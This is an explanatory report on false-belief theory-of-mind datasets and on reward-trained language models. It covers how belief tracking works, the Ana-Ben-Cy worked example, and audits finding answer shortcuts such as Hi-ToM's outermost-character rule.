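# Belief tracking and answer shortcuts in language models trained by reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind tasks

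## False-belief stories and training by reward

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or intend. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied it in children with short stories in which a character comes to hold a false belief. AI researchers later used the same stories to test language models, the programs behind chatbots. From 2025, several groups also trained models on such stories, rewarding each correct answer, and scores rose steeply. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), Lu, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Its accuracy on one set of difficult questions rose from 24% to 86%. GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 46% on the same questions.

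Researchers disagree about what a language model learns when it is trained by reward on false-belief stories. It may track beliefs by working out each answer from which events each character witnessed or was told about. Or it may have learned a shortcut, which is a rule that gives the right answer on these stories without using who witnessed what, or that holds only because of how the dataset was built. Such a rule might rely on the order of the sentences, for instance.

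### Sally, Anne and nested beliefs

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983. The best-known version, from 1985, is the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the marble to her own box. Test-takers must say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Anyone who has followed the story knows that the marble is in the box and has to set that knowledge aside. The examiner also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check whether the child has followed the events.

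The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If she had watched Anne move the marble, the right answer would be the box, and a child could get it right by reporting the marble's true location, without considering what Sally believes. A language model is in a similar position to the child, because it receives the full text, including the parts a character missed, and has to answer from that character's more limited view.

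Questions can also nest one belief inside another. "Where will Sally look for her marble?" is a first-order question because it concerns one person's belief about the world. "Where does Anne think Sally will look for her marble?" is second-order. A question's order is the number of mental states it nests, so a question about where the marble really is has order zero. People sometimes nest beliefs more deeply, at least for comic effect. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) takes its example from the television series *Friends*, where a character says, "They don't know that we know they know we know."

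### The datasets

Training and testing require hundreds or thousands of questions, far more than psychologists ever wrote by hand. For some datasets, a script assembles each story from fixed sentence patterns. The script can track what every character believes as the story unfolds, so it produces the correct answer along with the story. For other datasets, a language model writes the stories in more natural prose, but researchers have to do more work to check the answers. Seven datasets recur in the training studies and in the debate around them.

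ToMi is the oldest of these tests. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019) built it for *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* because they had found that programs could solve the existing tests through regularities in the data, without theory of mind. Their script discards stories until it has equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories. In a typical story, Jackson and Chloe are in a hall with a pair of boots in a bathtub. Jackson leaves, and Chloe moves the boots to the pantry. A model asked where Chloe thinks Jackson will search for the boots should answer "bathtub".

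Hi-ToM, a dataset by He and colleagues, tests higher orders of belief. In its script-generated stories, five characters go through one to three rounds of entering a room, moving an object and leaving. In half of the stories, some characters also make public or private claims, which are often false. Each story has five questions, one for each order from zero to four. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model when He and colleagues tested it in June 2023, answered just under 60% of the questions correctly.

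In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) created the ExploreToM stories with a program that searches possible sequences of events for those that lead a chosen model to answer badly. Some of the events were missing from earlier scripts, such as a person watching in secret or being present but distracted by a phone. A language model can then turn the bare plot into a natural-sounding narrative, so later studies report separate scores for "raw" and "infilled" stories.

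*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced BigToM, which also combines templates with a language model. The team designed a causal template with slots for what a character wants, sees and believes, and GPT-4 filled each slot with one sentence. The 200 filled templates, each used in 25 conditions, gave 5,000 items, including true-belief and false-belief versions of the same situation.

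Language models wrote the text for the other three datasets. For *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) had an OpenAI model write small talk among several people who leave and rejoin the conversation. In one example, Kailey goes for coffee while Linda describes her golden retriever. One question is what breed Kailey would think Linda's dog is, and the correct answer is that she doesn't know. *OpenToM* has longer narratives about characters with preferences and personalities. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) generated most of them with GPT-3.5 and revised by hand the 17.8% of drafts whose wording gave answers away. Some questions are about a character's attitude, such as how Sam feels when Amy puts his favourite rubber duck in her own backpack.

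Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) built *ToMATO* from conversations between two role-playing language models, each of which wrote down a private thought before it spoke. The published conversations omit these thoughts, which serve as the correct answers. The wrong options are thoughts that the same character had at other moments. The questions cover beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge.

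| Dataset | Who or what wrote the text | Form of the answers | Orders of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Script | Name of a place | 1–2 |
| Hi-ToM | Script | One of 15 options | 0–4 |
| ExploreToM | Program, with optional rewriting by a language model | Yes or no, or an object, container or room | 1–2 |
| BigToM | Template filled in by GPT-4 | One of two options | 1 |
| FANToM | Language model | Free text, a choice of two, a list of characters, or yes or no | 1–2 |
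| OpenToM | Language model, revised by people | Two or three options; free text in some later studies | 1–2 |
| ToMATO | Two language models in conversation | One of four options | 1–2 |

### The Clever Hans question

Researchers doubted high scores on such stories before the training studies began. In early 2023, some researchers claimed that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in the newest models. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, asked whether those models were more like Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Hans was actually relying on small, unintended cues from the people around him to stop tapping at the right moment.

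Shapira and colleagues tested 15 models on a range of tasks. GPT-3.5, the best of them on ToMi, scored 70% overall but 46% on the false-belief questions, which matter most. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on standard stories about a moved object, but zero when the researchers altered the stories so that the character could see through the container, an idea from the psychologist Tomer Ullman. It gave the answer that fits the usual Sally-Anne plot even though that plot no longer applied.

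This led them to caution that a language model's high score may have explanations other than theory of mind. A child who passes one such test probably has the ability, because psychologists have checked that the test measures it in children, but nobody has done the same for language models. They also proposed a strict standard, under which a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. That may be too strict, since the graduate students who served as the human baseline for another test, *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), averaged 85%.

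Later models scored higher, but it remained unclear whether they were tracking beliefs or using shortcuts. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) reports that GPT-4 matched people on questions up to the sixth order. Chen and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 beat the students on false-belief stories but trailed them by ten points across all tasks. They attributed its lead on false-belief stories to the strict templates of such stories and the many examples already in circulation. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this explanation because the company does not publish its training data. Training studies partly avoid this problem because the researchers choose the stories themselves and can compare the same model before and after training.

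### Copying answers and earning rewards

One of the two main ways to train a model on false-belief stories is supervised fine-tuning, in which researchers give the model a story, a question and the correct answer, and adjust its parameters to make that answer more probable. In most of these studies, the target is just the answer ("basket"), with no explanation of how to reach it.

In reward training, the model learns from responses it writes itself, not from text it is given to copy. It usually writes several responses to the same question, each with a reasoning trace (the text before the final answer) and then the answer, both between set markers. A simple program checks that the markers are in place, compares the answer with the stored one and assigns a score. Training then shifts probability from the lower-scoring responses to the higher-scoring ones. Most of the studies use an algorithm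 called GRPO, which compares each response's score with the scores of the other responses to the same question. Lu and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question.

Supervised fine-tuning and reward training therefore draw on the same information, the stored answers. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) kept explanations out of their supervised fine-tuning so that neither method had richer material. The methods differ in what happens between question and answer. Reward training makes the whole of a response that ends in the right answer more probable, including its reasoning. If good reasoning leads to right answers more often than bad reasoning does, the model should reason better over time, even without being shown examples of good reasoning.

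Two results from early 2025 made reward training on false-belief stories look promising. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with rewards for correct answers, mostly in mathematics and coding, and the model's responses grew longer and more accurate as training went on. Logic-RL then used a similar method to train a seven-billion-parameter model on artificial logic puzzles. The model began to check its own answers, and it also improved on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) cites these successes as its direct motivation. Training on false-belief stories might teach a skill that carried over to other questions about minds, as training on puzzles seemed to have done for mathematics.

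Lu and colleagues had a reservation from the start because mathematics and logic have explicit rules, whereas social reasoning also depends on common sense and unstated mental states. This contrast is weaker for templated stories, since the script fixes who can see what. A Hi-ToM story is in some ways closer to a logic puzzle than to a real misunderstanding between people. That makes correct answers easy to reward, but it also makes a high score weaker evidence of social reasoning in general.

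### One reward, two methods

Suppose a model trains on the Sally-Anne story. It could answer "basket" by working out that Sally left before the marble moved, or by following the rule "name the first container in the story". The program that assigns the reward checks the answer and the markers, so both methods earn the same score as long as the training stories follow the same pattern.

A high score also doesn't show that the written reasoning helped the model answer. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 94% on fourth-order questions when trained by supervised fine-tuning on answers alone, and 83% when trained by reward. To find out what a model has learned, researchers need other evidence, such as its reasoning traces, its answers to stories altered so that a shortcut fails, or its performance on tasks unlike those it trained on.

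The first studies to train language models by reward on false-belief stories reached different conclusions. Sarangi and Salam judged that their model had overfitted to the training datasets. Zhong and colleagues blamed the data, arguing that several popular datasets allow shortcuts and that reward training teaches sounder reasoning on those that do not.

### Which models these studies trained

Almost all of this evidence comes from small models, most with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. The five versions ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Sarangi and Salam used the seven-billion version, partly because it was small enough to train many times. Zhong and colleagues used the three- and seven-billion versions, plus one that also takes images.

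Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 41% on Hi-ToM before any extra training, where guessing among 15 options would give about 7%. Lu and colleagues got 52% on the same dataset when they asked the model to reason step by step, so the starting score depends a good deal on the prompt.

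The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, and also than GPT-4o, which the training studies often use for comparison. The three studies trained only small models on particular datasets, and a much stronger model might respond quite differently to the same rewards.

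## How to work out what each character believes

To judge whether a trained model tracks beliefs, researchers first need a clear account of what belief tracking involves. For stories about moved objects, it is a short procedure that a person could carry out with pencil and paper:

1. Keep a list of who is in the room, adding and removing names as characters enter and leave.
2. When an event shows where the object is, note the location and everyone who witnesses the event.
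3. Change each witness's belief to the new location, and leave everyone else's belief as it was.
4. For a nested question such as "Where does Ana think Ben thinks the ball is?", cut the story down to the events Ana witnessed. From those, keep only the events that she knows Ben witnessed. The last location left in the story is the answer.

A third-order question needs one more cut, for the third name. In *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*, Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2024) give a formal version for planning software. They define a function for each character that turns a sequence of events into the sequence the character believes took place. To find what Ana thinks Ben thinks, the software applies Ana's function to the story and then Ben's function to the result.

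Step 3 assumes that characters in these stories who miss an event believe nothing happened. Under Hu and colleagues' definition, a character is justified in believing something if she has seen evidence for it and no later evidence that it has changed. Real people don't always think this way. Someone who left two friends alone with a ball, for example, might suspect that one of them had moved it.

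### Ana, Ben and Cy

Ana, Ben and Cy are in a room, and a ball is in a box. Ana moves the ball to a bag and leaves. Ben moves it to a drawer and leaves. Cy then moves it to a shelf. The table shows the procedure applied to this story. "Ben→Ana" means where Ben thinks Ana thinks the ball is.

| Event | Witnesses | Reality | Ana | Ben | Cy | Ana→Ben | Ben→Ana | Ben→Cy | Cy→Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
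| The ball is in the box | Ana, Ben, Cy | box | box | box | box | box | box | box | box |
| Ana moves it to the bag, then leaves | Ana, Ben, Cy | bag | bag | bag | bag | bag | bag | bag | bag |
| Ben moves it to the drawer, then leaves | Ben, Cy | drawer | bag | drawer | drawer | bag | bag | drawer | drawer |
| Cy moves it to the shelf | Cy | shelf | bag | drawer | shelf | bag | bag | drawer | drawer |

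Ana is wrong about where the ball is and about where Ben thinks it is. When she last saw him, the ball was in the bag, and she doesn't know about the move he made after she left. Ben is also wrong about where the ball is, but he is right about where Ana thinks it is because he saw her leave. For the two pairs missing from the table, Ana→Cy and Cy→Ana, the final answer is the bag.

### A rule that needs no nesting

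Every answer in the last row of the table, apart from reality, is the last location that all the characters in the question witnessed together. Ana and Ben last saw the ball together in the bag, so the answer is "bag" whichever of them the question names first. For Ben and Cy, the answer is "drawer". A question about where Cy thinks Ben thinks Ana thinks the ball is involves all three characters, so the answer is again "bag".

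The rule works because everyone in the room can see who else is there, so Ana knows who witnessed each event with her. Keeping only the events Ana saw, and then only those she knows Ben saw, leaves exactly the events both witnessed. Each additional name in the question rules out the events that character missed. The order of the names therefore doesn't matter, and neither does repeating one. A fourth-order question takes one pass through the story, the same as a first-order question.

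*TimeToM* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns the same idea into a method for language models. The method lists the times at which each character could see what was going on, then finds the times that the lists share. A question about what John thinks Bob believes then becomes a question about what Bob believed during the times he and John shared. On second-order ToMi questions, GPT-4 scored 65.5% by itself and 94.5% with the full method. Some of that gain may come from other steps in the method, in which the model numbers the events and writes out each character's beliefs.

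### When Ana watches in secret

Suppose instead that Ana leaves the room but watches through a window as Ben moves the ball to the drawer. She can see Ben and Cy, and neither of them knows she is there. She walks away before Cy moves the ball.

| Where the ball is, according to | Everyone sees who is present | Ana watches in secret | The rule's answer when Ana watches in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
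| Ana | bag | drawer | drawer |
| Ana→Ben | bag | drawer | drawer |
| Ben→Ana | bag | bag | drawer (wrong) |
| Cy→Ana | bag | bag | drawer (wrong) |
| Ana→Ben→Ana | bag | bag | drawer (wrong) |
| Ben→Cy | drawer | drawer | drawer |

Full tracking still works. Ana's version of the story now includes Ben moving the ball, so she thinks he believes it is in the drawer. In Ben's version, Ana left before he moved it, so he thinks she believes it is in the bag. Ana also knows that Ben didn't see her, so the answer to the third-order question is that she thinks he thinks she believes it is in the bag.

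The rule still fails if "together" is read more strictly, so that an event counts only when the witnesses know about each other. The answer for Ana and Ben then goes back to "bag", which is right for Ben→Ana but wrong for Ana→Ben. Those two questions contain the same names but have different answers, so any rule that ignores the order of the names must get one of them wrong.

The rule can also fail for reasons other than secrecy. In an example from Hu and colleagues, two people take turns looking at a number in a box, and each can see when the other looks. The first sees a 2. Someone then lowers the number unnoticed, and the second sees a 1. Because the two never saw the number together, the rule can't be used to work out what each thinks the other believes. Yet the first person has good reason to think the second believes it is 2, and the second has good reason to think the first believes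 it is 1. The rule therefore requires that witnesses know who else is watching and that characters who miss an event don't know that others saw something.

According to Sclar and colleagues, the datasets before ExploreToM all met the first condition, that if two characters witnessed an action, each knew the other had. ExploreToM breaks that condition with secret observers and distracted characters. If Ana were distracted, the opposite error would occur, because Ben would think she had seen a move she had missed.

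### SymbolicToM and SimToM

Before the training studies, researchers had tried tracking beliefs for the model, or prompting the model to do it in steps. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymbolicToM, a program that keeps a separate record for each chain of characters. The record for Ben and Ana, for example, holds what Ben thinks Ana believes. The program goes through the story sentence by sentence, identifies who witnessed each change, and updates a record only if every character in its chain did. This builds the last-jointly-witnessed rule into the program. The language model then only has to answer a simple question, "Where is the ball?", from the story sentences used to build the matching record.

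SymbolicToM would need 5⁴ = 625 records to keep one for every chain in Hi-ToM, which has five characters and fourth-order questions. At most 30 of those records could differ, because the order of the names makes no difference under SymbolicToM's update rule.

SymbolicToM raised the ToMi score of the largest GPT-3 model the team tested by 38 percentage points, to 92%. The team also wrote three sets of stories with new structures, one of which has almost the same plot as the story of Ana, Ben and Cy. GPT-4 scored 58%, 62% and 97% on the three sets by itself and 100% on each with SymbolicToM. A smaller GPT-3 model that the team fine-tuned on 6,000 ToMi examples scored 98.5% on ToMi but only 51%, 68% and 32% on the new sets.

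Even so, a text doesn't always make clear who saw what. In one ToMi template, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object out of a basket in the yard. The dataset's answer is that Ethan still thinks the object is in the basket. In a small test with 20 people, Sclar and colleagues found that 80% gave this answer when Oliver moved a hat to a box, but only 20% did when he moved an apple to a pantry. A pantry is probably in the kitchen, where Ethan would have seen Oliver put the apple there.

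SimToM has the model do the tracking itself, using two prompts. In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) first asked a model which events a character knows about, then asked it the question with only those events in the prompt. On ToMi's false-belief questions, GPT-3.5 scored 67% when it answered directly, 34% when it reasoned step by step and 81% with SimToM. It scored 96% when people chose the events instead, so most of the remaining errors came from working out which events the character knew about.

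For a second-order question, SimToM filters the story once, for the outer character, so the model still has to work out the inner character's view when it answers. That may be why GPT-4 with SimToM scored 94% on first-order ToMi questions and 76% on second-order ones in Hou and colleagues' comparison. SimToM also did little for a smaller model on more varied questions, raising the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 46% to 50% on OpenToM in Zhong and colleagues' tests.

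### Three strategies and what they predict

The training studies mostly contrast reasoning with shortcuts. The story of Ana, Ben and Cy suggests three strategies, though this division is this report's analysis and not a finding from those studies. A model might use nested simulation, cutting the story down once for each name in the question, or it might use the last-jointly-witnessed rule. It might also use a shortcut tied to the dataset, such as the one Zhong and colleagues found in Hi-ToM, which gives the object's location at the moment the outermost character leaves. For Ben→Ana, that shortcut would give "drawer", but the right answer is "bag".

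Nested simulation and the last-jointly-witnessed rule both count as belief tracking because both depend on who witnessed what. *DEL-ToM* (2025) sets a stricter standard. It describes stories in dynamic epistemic logic, a formal system for how events change what people know and believe, and counts a model as tracking beliefs only if the model correctly derives the whole sequence of belief states. Otherwise, it argues, the model may just be guessing the final answer. This standard seems too strict where the last-jointly-witnessed rule is valid, since someone who answers "the bag, because Ana had left by then" has given a good reason and isn't guessing.

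If a model carried out each strategy without mistakes, the results should look like this:

| Strategy | Deeper questions | Altered stories | New question formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested simulation | Correct, but each level adds a step | Correct, even with secret or distracted observers | Correct for any question about who believes what |
| Last-jointly-witnessed rule | Correct, and about equally easy at every order | Correct if both conditions still hold; otherwise wrong on some questions | Correct if the question still comes down to a location and a set of names |
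| Shortcut tied to the dataset | Correct only where the deeper questions follow the same pattern | Wrong where the change breaks the pattern | Often wrong if the shortcut relies on the wording or the answer options |

A model could answer deeper questions correctly with any of the three strategies, so high accuracy on fourth-order questions after training on lower orders does not show which one it used.

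Altered stories are more useful, but the kind of alteration matters. If the characters leave in a new order or come back into the room, and everyone still sees who is present, a shortcut tied to the dataset could fail while the last-jointly-witnessed rule still works. Adding a secret observer could make the rule fail too, provided that the question depends on the secret observation. In one ExploreToM story that Lu and colleagues reprint, Lucas secretly watches Brody move a typewriter, but the question is where Evelyn will search for it after she has moved it herself. A model could answer correctly by giving the typewriter's true location.

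Questions in a new format can help distinguish belief tracking from answer shortcuts. A model that tracks who witnessed what already has the information it needs to answer "Which characters think the ball is in the bag?" A shortcut that picks out the first name in the question fails here because the question contains no names.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a small model might attempt nested simulation but mix up one name, and its wrong answer could look like one from a shortcut. Consistent success on questions that depend on a secret observer would be stronger evidence of nested simulation, because neither the last-jointly-witnessed rule nor a simple shortcut would produce it.

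### Checking the division against Hi-ToM

He and colleagues attach four assumptions to every Hi-ToM story. The first is that characters witness everything in a room until they leave it, and the second is that one character can infer another's mental state only if they have been in the same room or have communicated. They also specify that characters who enter a room observe everyone in it. In a story with one round of moves and no conversation, these conditions are enough to make the last-jointly-witnessed rule valid, so it gives the same answer as nested simulation on every question.

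The four assumptions don't settle what characters should conclude in stories with several rounds, because characters in the waiting room might see others go back to the room with the object, much like the two people who take turns looking into the box. Still, the rule gives the stored answer for a three-round example that Lu and colleagues print. The question is where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks a tangerine is. The correct answer is a blue pantry, because Chloe takes part only in the first round and the tangerine is there when she leaves, though it moves several times afterwards.

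The other two assumptions cover the stories in which characters make claims. Characters tend to lie, and making a claim doesn't change what the speaker believes. Listeners tend to trust a speaker who left the room after they did, and everyone knows the order in which the characters left. Everyone can hear a public claim, but only the speaker and listener know about a private one.

A character's claims can make the rule fail even when nobody is hiding. In a sample prompt from He and colleagues, William, Jack, Charlotte and Hannah all see a carrot in a red basket. Charlotte, who leaves after William, later announces that it is in a green envelope. The question is where Charlotte thinks Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is. The last place all four saw it together is the basket, but under the stated assumptions William trusts Charlotte and everyone knows it, so the answer should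 be the envelope.

The rule would work in this case if it treated a public claim as one more event that everyone witnesses. Private lies are harder to handle. Suppose Cy also leaves the room, and Ana then tells him privately that the ball is in the box. Cy left after Ana, so he doesn't trust her and still believes the ball is on the shelf. But He and colleagues also assume that speakers expect their listeners to believe them, so Ana thinks Cy thinks the ball is in the box. Cy has no reason to change his view that Ana thinks it is in the bag. The order of the names matters again, and only nested simulation answers both questions correctly.

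When Lu and colleagues trained their models with reinforcement learning, they kept only the first two assumptions in the prompt. If a training story included a claim, the model had to learn from the rewards alone which speakers a listener would trust.

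## Rules that find the answer without tracking beliefs

Zhong and colleagues came across shortcuts while comparing training methods. They started with Hi-ToM and FANToM because earlier studies had used them. After training on Hi-ToM, their model answered more than 95% of third- and fourth-order questions correctly but only 89.5% of first- and second-order ones, although higher-order questions are supposed to be harder. Its reasoning traces were also incoherent. When the researchers checked the stories by hand, they found a simple rule that gave almost every answer. They then searched eight datasets for similar rules and published the results at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

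### How the audit works

The audit has two parts, and a dataset that fails either one counts as prone to shortcuts. For the first part, the researchers draw a small labelled sample with roughly equal numbers of each type of question, each order and each answer. They ask a language model to read the sample and list rules that might predict the answers, such as choosing the first character mentioned or the longest option. They then write each rule as a short program that learns nothing, and run it on other questions from the same dataset. A rule h counts as a shortcut if

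A(h) − A₀ ≥ 0.2, where A₀ = max(1/K, M)

A(h) is the share of these held-out questions that the rule gets right. K is the number of answer options, so 1/K is the score from random guessing, and M is the score from always giving the most common answer. The rule has to beat the higher of these two scores by 20 percentage points. With two equally common options it needs 70%, but with the 15 options in Hi-ToM it may need only about 27%.

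The lead must also be unlikely to come from luck, which the researchers check with a binomial test at p < 0.05. Someone guessing between two options gets at least 14 out of 20 right about 6% of the time, so a rule with that score would fail. Guessing would hardly ever get 70 out of 100 right. The researchers run the whole search three times, and one successful rule is enough to flag the dataset.

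The second part looks for clues in the wording. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

I(Z;Y) = Σ p(z,y) log [ p(z,y) / (p(z) p(y)) ]

Z is a feature of an answer option, such as its length or its overlap with the story, and Y is whether the option is correct. The sum runs over every combination of the two. If the feature is unrelated to correctness, p(z,y) always equals p(z) × p(y), so every logarithm is zero and so is the sum. Zhong and colleagues divide the sum by the entropy of Y, which is the uncertainty about whether the option is correct before the feature is known, to get a score between 0 and 1. They average the scores across all features and flag a dataset if the average is at least 0.15.

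When two answers are equally likely, a yes-or-no clue that points to the right one 72% of the time would score about 0.15, so for a single clue this test is roughly as strict as the first. Averaging across clues makes it more lenient. A dataset with one perfect clue and nine useless ones would score 0.1 and pass.

Zhong and colleagues flagged ExploreToM, ToMi, FANToM and Hi-ToM. On each of these, the rules scored over ten points higher than GPT-4o did without any training. They judged OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM clean; the last two combine text with video. They did not audit BigToM.

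### Rules about rooms, containers and wording

| Dataset | Rule | Share of questions covered | Accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | For "In which room", name the only room in the story, or the most prominent one | 58% | 98% |
| ExploreToM | For questions about containers, name the last one mentioned | 42% | 72% |
| ToMi | If the question contains "really" or "now", name the final container | Not given | 100% |
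| ToMi | If the question contains "beginning", name the first container | Not given | 98% |
| FANToM | For "Does this person know", answer yes if the name appears in the short version of the conversation | Not given | 85% |
| FANToM | Between two options, reject the one saying the text "does not provide" the information | Not given | 100% |
| Hi-ToM | Name the object's location when the outermost character leaves | Not given | 95% overall, 99% at third and fourth order |

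The two ExploreToM rules together are right 87% of the time, and adding a rule that answers questions about the beginning with the first container raises this to 91%. Sclar and colleagues built the dataset partly because earlier ones relied on simple patterns, but their search for difficult stories did not necessarily remove such patterns, because a model can fail on a story that a simple rule would solve.

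The room rule's 98% accuracy is less of a concern than it seems. If a story has only one room, no character has reason to think the object is in another, so a model that tracked beliefs perfectly would give the same answer. Those questions are too easy to test theory of mind. The container rule is a better example of a shortcut because it ignores what characters know. It wrongly answers "box" on the Sally-Anne story. Its 72% accuracy suggests that most of the container questions don't depend on a false belief.

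Another problem with ExploreToM is the imbalance in its yes-or-no questions. Lu and colleagues found that "yes" is the correct answer to 22% of all ExploreToM questions and "no" to only 4%, so always answering "yes" to the yes-or-no questions would be right about 85% of the time. They left these questions out of training because early runs suggested that the imbalance kept the model from learning to reason correctly. The audit's formula can't detect this kind of imbalance when applied to yes-or-no questions alone, because always answering "yes" is then the baseline that a rule has to beat.

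The room and container rules cover 58% and 42% of ExploreToM, which leaves nothing for the 26% of questions with a yes-or-no answer. Zhong and colleagues may have left those questions out when they calculated the shares.

In ToMi, the two rules apply to questions about where an object really is or where it was at the beginning. These are the control questions from the Sally-Anne test, and naming the final or first container is the right way to answer them. Zhong and colleagues report 75% for the two rules across the dataset, but the rules don't help with questions about beliefs, so a model using both could still have to track beliefs to answer those.

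FANToM's "does not provide" rule also concerns facts, not beliefs. The rule about names, however, comes close to checking who was present. People who speak in a stretch of conversation normally hear what the others say, so a person's name in the text is decent evidence that they know what was said. The rule would fail if someone mentioned that Kailey was still out getting coffee, because her name would appear even though she had heard nothing.

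### The outermost character in Hi-ToM

Hi-ToM's rule, which prompted the audit, answers a nested question with the object's location when the outermost character leaves. The outermost character is the first one named in the question. For "Where does Ben think Ana thinks the ball is?", the rule gives the ball's location when Ben leaves and uses no information about Ana.

He and colleagues had tried to prevent shortcuts based on position. In earlier datasets, including ToMi, either the right answer was always one of the last two containers in the story, or the story had only two containers. In Hi-ToM, the correct answers are spread fairly evenly through the story, with 18.8% to 28.7% in each quarter. This defeats a rule like "name the last container", but a rule tied to a character's exit can still work because the exit can come at any point.

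The story of Ana, Ben and Cy shows where the rule fails. Ana puts the ball in a bag and leaves, Ben moves it to a drawer and leaves, and Cy moves it to a shelf. Suppose Cy then leaves too, as everyone in Hi-ToM does at the end of a round.

| Question | Correct answer | Outermost-character rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Ana think Ben thinks the ball is? | bag | bag |
| Where does Ana think Cy thinks the ball is? | bag | bag |
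| Where does Ben think Cy thinks the ball is? | drawer | drawer |
| Where does Ben think Ana thinks the ball is? | bag | drawer (wrong) |
| Where does Cy think Ben thinks the ball is? | drawer | shelf (wrong) |
| Where does Cy think Ana thinks the ball is? | bag | shelf (wrong) |

Cy saw Ana leave while the ball was in the bag, so he thinks she still believes it is there. The rule uses only the ball's location when Cy himself leaves, so it gives "shelf". It is right whenever the outermost character leaves first, because that is also the last moment when all the characters in the question see the object together. Otherwise, it is right only if the object is in the same place when the outermost character leaves as it was when they all last saw it together.

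This makes the reported 99% puzzling. According to He and colleagues, the script randomly picks the characters for each question and randomly decides whether each character moves the object before leaving. The next table shows how often the rule should work in a story with one round and no claims, if each character has a 50% chance of moving the object. It also includes an even cruder rule, which ignores the names in the question and answers with where the object was when the first person left.

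| Order of question | Location when the outermost character leaves | Location when the first person leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 39–60% |
| 2 | 65–75% | 61–70% |
| 3 | 51–67% | 78–80% |
| 4 | 43–63% | 90% |

The lower figures apply if the object never returns to a container it has left, and the higher ones if it moves between only two containers. On a fourth-order question, the outermost character is the first of the four to leave only a quarter of the time. The rule should therefore do worse as questions get deeper, but Zhong and colleagues report that it does better. Claims should lower its score further, since they can change what characters believe after everyone has left.

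The questions in the dataset may be less random than He and colleagues describe, or the program that Zhong and colleagues ran may differ from the rule they state. If the program used the earliest exit among all the characters named, for instance, it would be equivalent to the last-jointly-witnessed rule, which is a form of belief tracking. The 95% overall figure is also hard to interpret, because each story has a question about where the object really is, which names no character and so needs a different rule.

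The cruder rule fits the surprising pattern that led to the audit. A fourth-order question names four of the five characters, so at least one of the first two people to leave must be among them. In a one-round story without claims, the answer is always the object's location at one of those two exits. A model could score about 90% by learning to favour early locations. Lu and colleagues' reward-trained models scored between 83% and 94.5% on fourth-order questions, though some of their stories may have had several rounds. But the pattern alone can't show which rule a model has learned, because a model that used the last-jointly-witnessed rule might also do better on these questions, since it would have fewer moments to consider.

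### Which exit counts?

In stories with several rounds, characters leave more than once, and the outermost-character rule doesn't specify which exit it refers to. In the three-round tangerine story that Lu and colleagues print, the question starts with Oliver, then Chloe, and the stored answer is the blue pantry. Oliver leaves three times. The tangerine is in the pantry the first two times, but he moves it to a red drawer just before the third. The rule is right if it refers to his first exit and wrong if it refers to his last.

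According to slides from a talk about the audit by Zhong and colleagues, the answer holds "regardless of what happens afterward", which suggests that the rule refers to the first exit but doesn't quite settle it. The released code for Hi-ToM doesn't settle it either. The file *Hi-ToM_Dataset / oracle.py* stores a separate belief for every ordered chain of up to four characters, so Oliver's view of Chloe's belief has a different entry from Chloe's view of Oliver's. The file contains no rule about the outermost character's exit, which is a regularity the auditors noticed in the finished stories.

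The first exit is the more natural reading, but even with that reading the rule gets the tangerine question right partly by luck. Chloe leaves before Oliver in the first round, so the answer depends on what she saw. Oliver's exit gives the same location only because nobody moved the tangerine after she left and before he did.

### Why questions about beliefs are more exposed

Zhong and colleagues concluded that questions are especially prone to shortcuts if they only require keeping track of events, as most questions about beliefs do. Questions about intentions were less prone to them. One reason is that the answer to a belief question in a templated story is usually a container named in the text, and it depends on a few kinds of event that a script arranges in much the same way each time. A rule about containers or exits therefore has a good chance of giving the right answer.

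Zhong and colleagues discuss an OpenToM question about attitude. Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, but someone moves the banana away from him. The model has to say whether his attitude is positive, neutral or negative. To answer, it needs to know what Matthew wants and that the banana was moved away, and it needs some idea of how people react when they don't get what they want. The banana's location isn't enough, because the same move might please someone who hated bananas.

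The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, since the audit flags whole datasets and covers only eight. The unflagged datasets also differ from the rest in other ways. In ToMATO, for example, the wrong options are also the character's own thoughts, which makes them harder to rule out by their wording. OpenToM and ToMATO contain questions about locations or beliefs, so a dataset can include such questions and still pass the audit.

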